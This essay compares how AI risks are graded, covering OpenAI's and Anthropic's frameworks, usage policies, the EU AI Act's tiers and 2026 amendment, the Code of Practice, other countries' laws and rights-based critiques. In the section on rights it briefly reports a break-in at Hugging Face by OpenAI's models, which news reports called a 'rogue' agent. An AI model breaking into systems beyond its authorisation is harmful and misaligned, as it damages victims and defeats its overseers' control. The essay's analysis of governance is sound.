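OpenAI released three models with its highest cyber grade, "Critical", within 11 weeks. The grade means that a model is dangerous enough to need the strongest safeguards, which OpenAI concluded these models had. It evidently doesn't mean that a model is unacceptable. Because the scale has no higher grade, a later model that was ten times better at breaking into computers would get the same label.

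### A "low" risk from a powerful model

In November 2026, the trade news site Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "low". This rating and OpenAI's "Critical" measure different things, so comparing them does not show that Mythos is the safer model.

OpenAI grades what Astra could do in cybersecurity without restrictions, while Anthropic grades the remaining risk of Mythos itself acting harmfully, given its tendencies and the controls around it. Similarly, a laboratory may store a virus from the most dangerous class and still have a low risk of accidental release, because the class describes only the virus, while the risk also depends on the building and staff.

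One model could therefore receive both ratings. Anthropic's "low" doesn't mean that Mythos is bad at hacking, and it doesn't cover criminals who use the model. The closest equivalent in OpenAI's documents is its conclusion that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, although that conclusion also covers misuse.

### Grading uses

Companies also have usage policies, which grade what people do with a model. A policy usually bans some uses and allows others on conditions, such as human review or proof of the user's identity. These policies can cover harms too small for a capability framework, such as a single case of fraud.

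Under its current rules for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI bans malicious cyber activity for everyone. It also blocks some work that could serve attack or defence, such as large-scale searches for flaws, unless the user belongs to a programme for vetted security specialists. Organisations can apply for their staff, and individuals must verify their identity. Members who want the programme's extra cyber functions must also turn on stronger account security. They are still monitored and can't get help with the most dangerous tasks.

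OpenAI's grade for a use depends on the user and purpose as well as on the output. For example, a vetted specialist who wants to check that a repair works may ask Astra to write a program that exploits a newly found flaw. OpenAI may allow this but refuse the same request from someone with an ordinary account, although the model's ability is the same.

This is more precise than a single grade for the model, but it relies on the company recognising who is asking and why. Someone can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across several accounts, or take over a vetted user's account. OpenAI looks for such patterns and can restrict or ban accounts. It accepts that its systems will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

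A company can move a risk from its framework to its usage policy. OpenAI did this with persuasion in 2025 because the risks didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. It now relies on measures such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigating influence operations. As a result, no level of persuasive ability triggers extra safeguards under the framework.

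### Who decides what is intolerable

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI (2025) cited the Preparedness Framework when it reported on its progress.

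A capability threshold only partly fulfils the promise. It identifies models that could create an intolerable risk, but the company still has to say how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, offer guidance on this in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They advise companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because the harm could occur before complete data are available. Like Barrett and colleagues, they recommend leaving a margin of safety.

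Their recommendations cover eight areas, including weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy, which resemble entries on the companies' own lists. The companies' lists largely omit other areas, such as toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. A company that considers only sudden catastrophes could therefore meet all its own thresholds while its products caused widespread discrimination.

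Critics object that companies shouldn't set limits they can also revise, since they profit from releasing models. The frameworks give some support to this objection. Under a "marginal risk" clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework dropped an earlier promise to pause training whenever the required safeguards weren't ready. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell who is applying the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report.

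The companies reply that fixed rules would soon be wrong. OpenAI wrote its first framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the top thresholds, and has since learned more about the threats and testing. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead and leave the world less safe. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm the competitor's release, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

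This is a good argument for allowing revisions, but a weaker one for letting the developer approve them alone. If every company only had to be slightly stricter than the least careful one, that company would in effect set the standard for all of them. The timing of a revision also matters. A threshold revised a year before a model reaches it probably reflects new evidence, but one revised just as a finished model awaits release could reflect commercial pressure. An outside body with access to the test results would be better able to tell which.

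Governments have begun to take over part of this role. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), on its duties under a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to this document, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same model could cross a risk threshold in one document and not in the other.

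## The risk tiers of the EU AI Act and other laws

A legal tier is a category in a law that fixes which duties or bans apply to an AI system. Companies can't rewrite these tiers the way OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their own thresholds. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the EU's binding AI Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most other regulators' efforts.

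The main advantage of legal tiers is that a company can find out its duties in advance. A firm that plans to sell software in the EU for sorting job applications can look up that purpose in an annex to the Act before writing any code. It doesn't need to estimate how many applicants the software will wrongly reject, which nobody could do reliably at that stage.

Legal tiers also impose the same duties on competing firms that sell the same kind of software, even if one firm takes a more relaxed view of the risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a high-risk classification should have the same effect in every member state. The people who set the tiers are accountable for their decisions. The European Parliament approved changes to the Act in June 2026 in a public vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according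 to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

A legislature that lists uses by risk has to foresee which uses will matter, and its list can go out of date. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new Act, and must review the list every year.

### How the Act assigns a tier

People usually picture the Act's four levels as a pyramid, as on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, labels the top level "prohibited" instead of "unacceptable" and the third "transparency risks" instead of "limited risk". The Parliament's labels are closer to how the Act works. Transparency duties apply to a system because of what it does, such as holding a conversation, and they can apply on top of the high-risk duties. The levels can therefore overlap, although a pyramid suggests that they are exclusive.

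A provider can find a system's tier by working down this table, after checking that the Act covers the system at all.

| Tier | What puts a system there | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A practice that the article describes | A ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
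| High-risk by purpose (Article 6 and Annex III) | An intended use on the list, unless an exemption applies | Risk management, good data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk by product (Article 6 and Annex I) | A role in the safety of a regulated product | Broadly the same, as part of the product's approval | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Conversing with people, generating content, and a few other functions | Telling people about the AI, or marking its output | 2 August 2026, with four more months for marking by older systems |
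| No specific duties | None of the above | Only general duties, such as supporting staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |

The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which excludes a good deal of ordinary software. It applies to companies outside the EU if they sell a system in the EU or people there use its output. It does not cover military and national security uses, systems that exist only for scientific research, or people who use AI only for personal purposes.

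### Prohibited practices

The Commission counts nine prohibited practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits
- indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
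- using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics, such as religion
- live biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate material without consent, or child sexual abuse material

The Act itself now has ten lettered points, because it lists intimate material and child sexual abuse material separately.

The conditions for the EU AI Act's bans vary. Manipulation is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on scraping facial images has no such condition, so a company can break it whether or not anyone can show harm. Several bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, if national law allows it and they meet strict conditions. Employers and schools may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

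The ban on intimate and abusive material comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so an accidental output doesn't count. An image generator can therefore move in or out of the prohibited tier depending on its safeguards.

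### High-risk by product or by purpose

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

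A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A system qualifies this way only if its provider intends it for a specific use listed under one of these areas, such as judging whether a person should get a loan. Nobody has to show that the particular system is dangerous.

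Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. A provider who relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

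The distinctions can be fine in education. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page applies the draft guidelines to dozens of tools, including these.

| Tool | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes marks for exams that count towards a final grade | High-risk | It evaluates learning outcomes |
| Averages the marks that a student has already received | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
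| Checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | Exempt | Improves completed work |
| Flags marking that departs from an instructor's usual pattern | Exempt | Detects deviations for a person to review |
| Suggests questions for a teacher to use in assessing a student's readiness for a course | Exempt | Preparatory task |
| Corrects a learner's pronunciation, with no effect on grades | Not a listed use | The learner uses it only to improve |

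Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself lower a system's risk tier. A tool that proposes exam marks stays high-risk even if a teacher approves every mark, because its purpose hasn't changed. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk classification. A provider also can't avoid the tier by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. If several modules or agents together serve a listed purpose, the Commission would classify the combination.

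One of the education examples is hard to reconcile with the rule on profiling. The Commission would exempt a tool that analyses a student's keystrokes and mouse movements to confirm a human invigilator's suspicion of cheating, because it improves work the invigilator has already done. But EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including behaviour. The Commission's guidance also treats software that assigns children to schools by home address and siblings' attendance as profiling. Analysing a student's typing for signs of cheating seems a clearer case, so the tool should probably be high-risk.

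The Commission may still correct this, because its guidelines are a draft from May 2026. It plans a final version for the end of the year, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A chatbot and an exam-grading tool

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot to the public in the EU. The chatbot is an AI system, so the AI Act covers it. Offering it is not in itself a prohibited practice, though the provider would break Article 5 by designing it to manipulate users in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The chatbot is also not part of a regulated product.

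Annex III is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because people can use one for almost anything on the list, including ranking job applicants and marking essays. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intends, which the European Commission would look for in everything the provider publishes, from technical documents to advertisements. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended and the chatbot as high-risk. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertisements showed a recruiter using the chatbot to rank candidates.

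Two identical chatbots could therefore be in different tiers if their makers market them differently. This makes some sense, since buyers rely on what a seller tells them a product is for. But it also gives companies a reason to formally exclude high-risk uses that they know many customers will try anyway.

If the provider does set clear limits, only transparency duties apply. The provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses the chatbot professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the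 duties began to apply.

Suppose another company builds the same model into a tool that marks university exams. The tool is also within the Act's scope. Marking answers isn't a prohibited practice, though using the tool to infer students' emotions from webcam footage would be. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists the evaluation of learning outcomes. The exemption doesn't apply, since proposing a mark is more than a preparatory or procedural task.

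A high-risk AI tool that grades students' work can also have transparency duties. If students can ask the tool to explain a grade, the provider must make sure they know they are talking to an AI system. The provider may also have to label the written feedback as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. These duties under Article 50 apply in addition to the high-risk requirements.

The tool's maker is its provider, and the university is the deployer. A university that changed a general chatbot's intended purpose to marking exams could itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing. The 2026 amendment excuses original providers from this if they have clearly specified that their systems should not be turned into high-risk ones, which gives chatbot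 companies another reason to state limits.

The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would include the chatbot if one company made both the chatbot and its model. National authorities would normally supervise the exam tool, because its maker uses another company's model.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The exam tool's high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies would have had little help in meeting them. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the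 Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines, and that this delay played a key role in speeding up the amendment.

The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). Both signed the amendment on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which doesn't match the official record. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. It postponed the duties for those systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I systems by a year, to 2 August 2028.

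A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of an exam-grading tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies after the rules start to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Software companies update their products often, so how long a system stays exempt will depend largely on which changes regulators consider significant.

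The postponement weakens the argument that legal tiers make duties predictable. A company that hired staff to be ready for August 2026 spent money earlier than it needed to and would have done better to wait. However, the amendment did not change the Annex III list, so a company that had classified its system by purpose would still have the right tier.

### A separate track for general-purpose models

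The tiers apply to systems with an intended purpose. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems, so it has no single purpose that would determine its tier. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models, and the Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations. According to the Parliament's timeline, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

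All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market or spread widely through society. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. For a typical language model, one can estimate the number as

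training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would need about 1.08 × 10^25, just above it.

The two models would probably be about equally dangerous. The threshold is still useful because a company can calculate the figure before training starts, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

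Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties depend on the model, so they apply whether it is used in a chatbot or an exam-grading tool. The grading tool's risk tier depends on its purpose, so using a much smaller model would not change it.

### The Code of Practice

The Act is brief about how to assess systemic risk, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and a provider that uses neither the Code nor a standard must show by other adequate means that it complies.

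The Code's chapter on safety and security covers much the same ground as the companies' own frameworks, in roughly this order:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It can also take account of the model's tendencies or of numerical estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
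3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model.

The law therefore requires companies to have acceptance criteria but doesn't set them. Two companies could sign the same Code and accept different levels of risk, which weakens the equal treatment that legal tiers are supposed to provide. The law allows this because nobody yet knows enough to write a good common threshold for risks such as loss of control, and a poor one would be hard to remove.

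The Code still restricts companies more than a purely voluntary framework would. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but a company that follows the Code has to assess harmful manipulation. The Code also requires a tier above the model's current level. OpenAI's scale alone would no longer meet that requirement, because OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top grade on the scale.

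The Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities within the company, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes as overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This should make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody was responsible for a decision.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no prohibited tier for models, but the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a particular model.

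### Laws outside the EU

Other legislatures use similar words for quite different arrangements.

| Law | Stage | What it grades | Is there a banned tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | "High-impact" AI, by field of use, with separate duties for generative AI and very large systems | No |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026 | Systems, as high, medium or low risk | No, but there is a separate list of prohibited acts |
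| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Approved by the Senate in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies | Systems, mainly by purpose, as excessive or high risk | Yes, "excessive risk" |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers, by the computing power they use in training and their revenue | No |

South Korea's law regulates "high-impact" AI much as the EU regulates its high-risk tier, but it has no tier of prohibited uses. High-impact AI could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, health care, hiring, lending and the assessment of school pupils. Operators must manage the risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight. The administrative fines are small, up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

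In Vietnam, high-risk systems are those that could seriously damage life, health, legal rights or national security. Medium-risk systems are those that could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. The medium-risk category overlaps with the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU Act, but in Vietnam it is a risk level, and each system has only one level. Earlier drafts had a fourth level for unacceptable risk. The final law instead prohibits certain acts, such as using AI to imitate real people in order to deceive, so a banned act can involve a system from any of the three levels.

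Brazil's bill is the closest to the EU model. It would ban systems of excessive risk, including some kinds of social scoring and manipulation, and impose assessments and other duties on high-risk systems in fields such as education, employment and justice. The Senate's text also has separate rules for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and has no tiers of use. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. South Korea also uses 10^26 operations as the threshold for its largest systems. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would trigger systemic-risk duties in the EU but no duties under SB 53.

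Large developers in California must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. As in the EU's Code, each company chooses its own thresholds. But the law defines the harm they must address as certain kinds of single incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as starting at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be catastrophic under California law but far too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

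## What the grade applies to, who sets it and what follows

OpenAI's "Critical", the EU AI Act's "high-risk" and HSE's "unacceptable" are grades of different things, so they are not points on one scale. The table compares the four main approaches.

| | Harm taxonomies | Expected-harm scales | Company thresholds | Legal tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the label | An event, or a kind of harm that someone has described | A risk over a stated period | A model's abilities | A practice or an intended use, with separate rules for general-purpose models |
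| Who assigns it | Researchers, auditors and people who record incidents | Safety regulators, risk managers or panels of experts | The company that develops the model | Legislators write the tiers, and providers place their own systems in them under supervision |
| When | After an incident, or while compiling known risks | Before an activity starts, and at later reviews | Before release, and sometimes during training | Years ahead for the tier, before sale for the system |
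| On what evidence | News reports and published frameworks | Past frequencies and expert estimates | Tests of what the model can do | Mainly the provider's description of the purpose |
| What follows | Nothing automatic | Precautions, or a refusal to go ahead | Safeguards, limited release or a halt | Duties, bans and fines |

Labels can therefore differ without contradicting each other. A model that OpenAI rates Critical for hacking could run a tool that marks exams. The tool would be high-risk under the AI Act because of its purpose, and a wrong mark would count as an accidental, AI-caused harm in the MIT taxonomy.

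A taxonomy can still lead to action. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* sorts more than 2,200 protective measures from 47 frameworks by the risk they address and who would carry them out. Adopting them is voluntary, whereas a provider that ignores the requirements of a legal tier can be fined.

The main disagreements are about how to assign a tier, whether harm to rights should be graded on a scale, how to treat models with no single purpose, and who may call a risk unacceptable.

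### A list or an assessment of the case

A legislature can judge a type of use in advance, which is an abstract assessment. Or it can have someone judge each system in its actual setting, which is a concrete one. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act starts from the legislature's abstract assessment but leaves several concrete ones to companies:

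- Under Article 5, a company whose system exploits people's vulnerabilities has to judge whether significant harm is reasonably likely, because the ban depends on it.
- Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk tier by judging that it poses no significant risk.
- Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system has to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

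The Commission has a similar task when it adds a use to the high-risk list, since the new use must be at least as risky as those already there. The Act defines risk in the usual way, by probability and severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found that the Commission's documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines, give no method for calculating it.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) summarises critics' complaint that the Act's tiers are largely static. A system's tier depends mainly on whether its purpose appears on a list drawn up beforehand, not on how likely or severe the harm is where people use the system. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it ranks 20 a year for a small firm or a million. A companion chatbot with millions of lonely users would normally have only transparency duties, because companionship isn't on the list. NIST's framework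 instead recommends that organisations measure risk in context and keep measuring it.

According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Commission can add or remove uses from the list and change the conditions for the exemption, so "static" is a slightly unfair description. Still, amending a list takes much longer than reassessing one system.

Defenders of the list value certainty. In January 2026, when the Commission was about to miss its deadline for the guidelines, senior official Renate Nikolay said the guidelines needed to provide legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Vera Lúcia Raposo is critical of the Act, but in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) she gives another reason to want clear rules, which is that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it. A start-up can read a list, but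 it may not be able to afford a risk assessment that would stand up to a regulator's questions.

A concrete assessment also lets the assessor choose a convenient answer, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, the assessor can choose which event's probability to report. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms someone in one of every 10 million conversations and holds a million conversations a day. Its provider could correctly report either a risk of 0.00001% per conversation or about 36 cases of serious harm a year.

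Another way is to collect very little data. A provider that treats the observed rate of harm as the probability can report zero until it observes a harm. If it examined 1,000 decisions and found none, a standard statistical rule for 95% confidence says the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 harms in a million decisions. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make this kind of selection easier to spot.

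The order of assessment also affects which harms are considered. An assessor who starts with severity discards mild harms before estimating probabilities, so a rare catastrophe stays under consideration. Starting with probability may exclude it. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first. Its ban on live facial recognition by police has exceptions but doesn't depend on how probable the harm is. For the uses in Annex III, a low probability of harm matters only afterwards, when a provider claims the exemption.

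On this reading, the Act already contains a compromise. It classifies systems by a list unless a concrete assessment justifies an exception. That seems sensible for a regulator that can't examine every product, but exceptions need a method of assessment, or the least scrupulous providers will use them most. Companies can also keep both kinds of result. Dhiman's scheme records a system's classification under the Act alongside the results from NIST's framework and an international management standard, keeping each separate.

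Regulators could test the list once the high-risk duties apply, from December 2027. They would need independent assessors to measure the harm from a random sample of systems, some on the list and some not. If the listed systems did much more harm than the others, the list would be working as intended. If the two groups' results overlapped heavily, regulators should rely more on concrete assessments. Providers that use the exemption must register, so regulators could also audit a sample of them to see how many had underrated their systems' risk.

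Incident reports would be easier to gather. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing risk assessment on the severity of harms in recorded incidents, because existing methods often focus on internal compliance and neglect real consequences. But a count of incidents doesn't show how many people used each system without trouble, so it can't replace the sample.

### Whether harm to rights belongs on a scale

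Some critics object to the language of risk itself. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that companies and policymakers present risk as an objective property of a model, although it results from human choices about what to name and measure. Words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" draw attention to technical fixes and the company's own exposure, and away from what happened to people's rights, who is accountable and how victims can get redress.

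Their example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. News reports described a "rogue" agent and out-of-control AI. An independent investigation excluded governance, even though it detailed several human design decisions that contributed to the break-in.

This is mainly an argument about which harms get attention, and a risk manager could accept it and add more rights to the assessment. A deeper objection is that a right limits what others may do to a person, even for a good cause, while a calculation of expected harm lets enough small benefits outweigh any violation. Suppose a tool for checking welfare claims saves a million taxpayers €10 each but wrongly cuts off 100 claimants, who lose €20,000 each and cannot appeal. The savings are €10 million and the losses are €2 million, so the calculation favours the tool. Someone who believes that every claimant has a right to an effective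 remedy would still reject it, even if the savings were ten times as large.

Risk managers can reply that they have to rank harms to rights in any case, because nobody can prevent all of them at once. Courts rank them too, since they have to consider how serious a restriction on a right is when deciding whether it is proportionate. Courts sometimes even value a violation in money. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country.

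The €400 is weaker support than it looks because it is compensation for a past violation, not payment for permission to commit another. The Commission said in its 2021 impact assessment that it couldn't quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

Gasiola and colleagues would use an ordinal scale, which ranks interferences from slight to severe without giving them a monetary value. Past court decisions could help to set the order, for example if judges repeatedly find that data protection outweighs a company's commercial freedom in one kind of case. Such a scale can help an organisation decide what to fix first. It can't show whether 1,000 slight interferences are worse than one severe one, so it doesn't support the arithmetic needed to calculate expected harm.

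The objection is also hard to apply when harm is uncertain. Any hiring tool or human recruiter might discriminate, so a rule against any chance of violating a right would forbid hiring altogether. Gasiola and colleagues argue that when a system affects the core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. But they also allow such a system to move from the prohibited tier to the high-risk tier if the harm is very unlikely. These claims are consistent only if "always" refers to violations that are certain or likely. So even people who treat rights as absolute limits need to estimate probabilities.

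Human rights researchers have begun to produce such estimates. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, by Raman, Chabot and Popken, proposes a computational method for evaluating a generative model's human rights risk, based on the UN's principles for business.

### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has tried to grade these harms without putting a monetary value on them. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a voluntary assessment of an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation using it studies the system and its setting, consults the people the system may affect, assesses the possible harms and plans how to prevent or remedy them. The organisation can skip steps that a low-risk system doesn't need.

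For each possible harm, the organisation considers four variables. The first three together make up severity. The examples in the last column apply the variables to the welfare tool.

| Variable | What the assessor considers | Welfare tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is, especially for vulnerable people | A late payment is an inconvenience to one claimant and means eviction for another |
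| Scope | How many people it affects, for how long, and what share of each group | 100 people among a million taxpayers, but perhaps a large share of disabled claimants in one town |
| Reversibility | How far victims can get back to where they were, and with how much effort | Back payments restore the money but not the lost home |
| Probability | How likely the harm is, given the data and the context | The share of valid claims that the tool wrongly rejects |

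Measuring both the share of a group affected and the total number is better than counting the total alone. In a similar example from the Council of Europe, poor people are highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits, and an average over the whole population would hide this.

HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the variables. An organisation may use numbers, a risk matrix, rules or a qualitative judgement, and the choice can change the result. Suppose two tools are equally likely to cause harm, and an assessor scores the scale, scope and irreversibility of that harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the most severe. Tool A scores 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 4 for irreversibility, while Tool B scores 3 for each. Tool A is worse if the scores are added (10 to 9), but Tool B is worse if they are multiplied (27 to 20). The Council of Europe advises assessors to consider both grave harm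 to a few people and slight harm to many, but it doesn't say which should take priority.

To deal with the conflict between rights and benefits, the method has the organisation consider early on whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks, and whether its use is incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The welfare tool's benefits might outweigh its risks, but its use might still be incompatible because people can't appeal. Adding an appeals process might make it compatible.

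Using both tests is better than relying on either alone. The compatibility test keeps everyone else's savings from outweighing the harm to the 100 claimants, and the grades help with the many systems that violate nobody's rights outright but could do some damage. But HUDERIA doesn't define "incompatible", and it leaves the choice of method to public authorities or the team responsible for the system. A team that wants to launch its product could interpret the term and choose the method in its own favor.

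Courts have to decide, right by right, whether one person's right may give way to other people's benefits. Neither measurement nor the AI Act's tiers can settle that for them. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that a system's use isn't lawful just because the system appears among their examples. A ruling on a system that met every requirement of the Act but still violated someone's rights would show how much protection the tier gives a company in court. Evidence can show whether the grades are accurate. For example, researchers could follow up claimants whose losses an assessor had rated reversible and find out how many got their money and homes back.

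### Models without a single purpose

The high-risk list fits general chatbots badly because they have no single purpose. The EU Council's 2022 draft of the Act would have extended high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer criticised this approach in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). Such a model can do almost anything, so its developer would have had to manage the risks of every conceivable use, including many that would never occur. Large companies might have afforded this, but smaller ones probably couldn't. Hacker and colleagues recommended minimum standards for all large generative models, high-risk duties only for concrete high-risk applications, and cooperation between model developers and the companies that build on their models.

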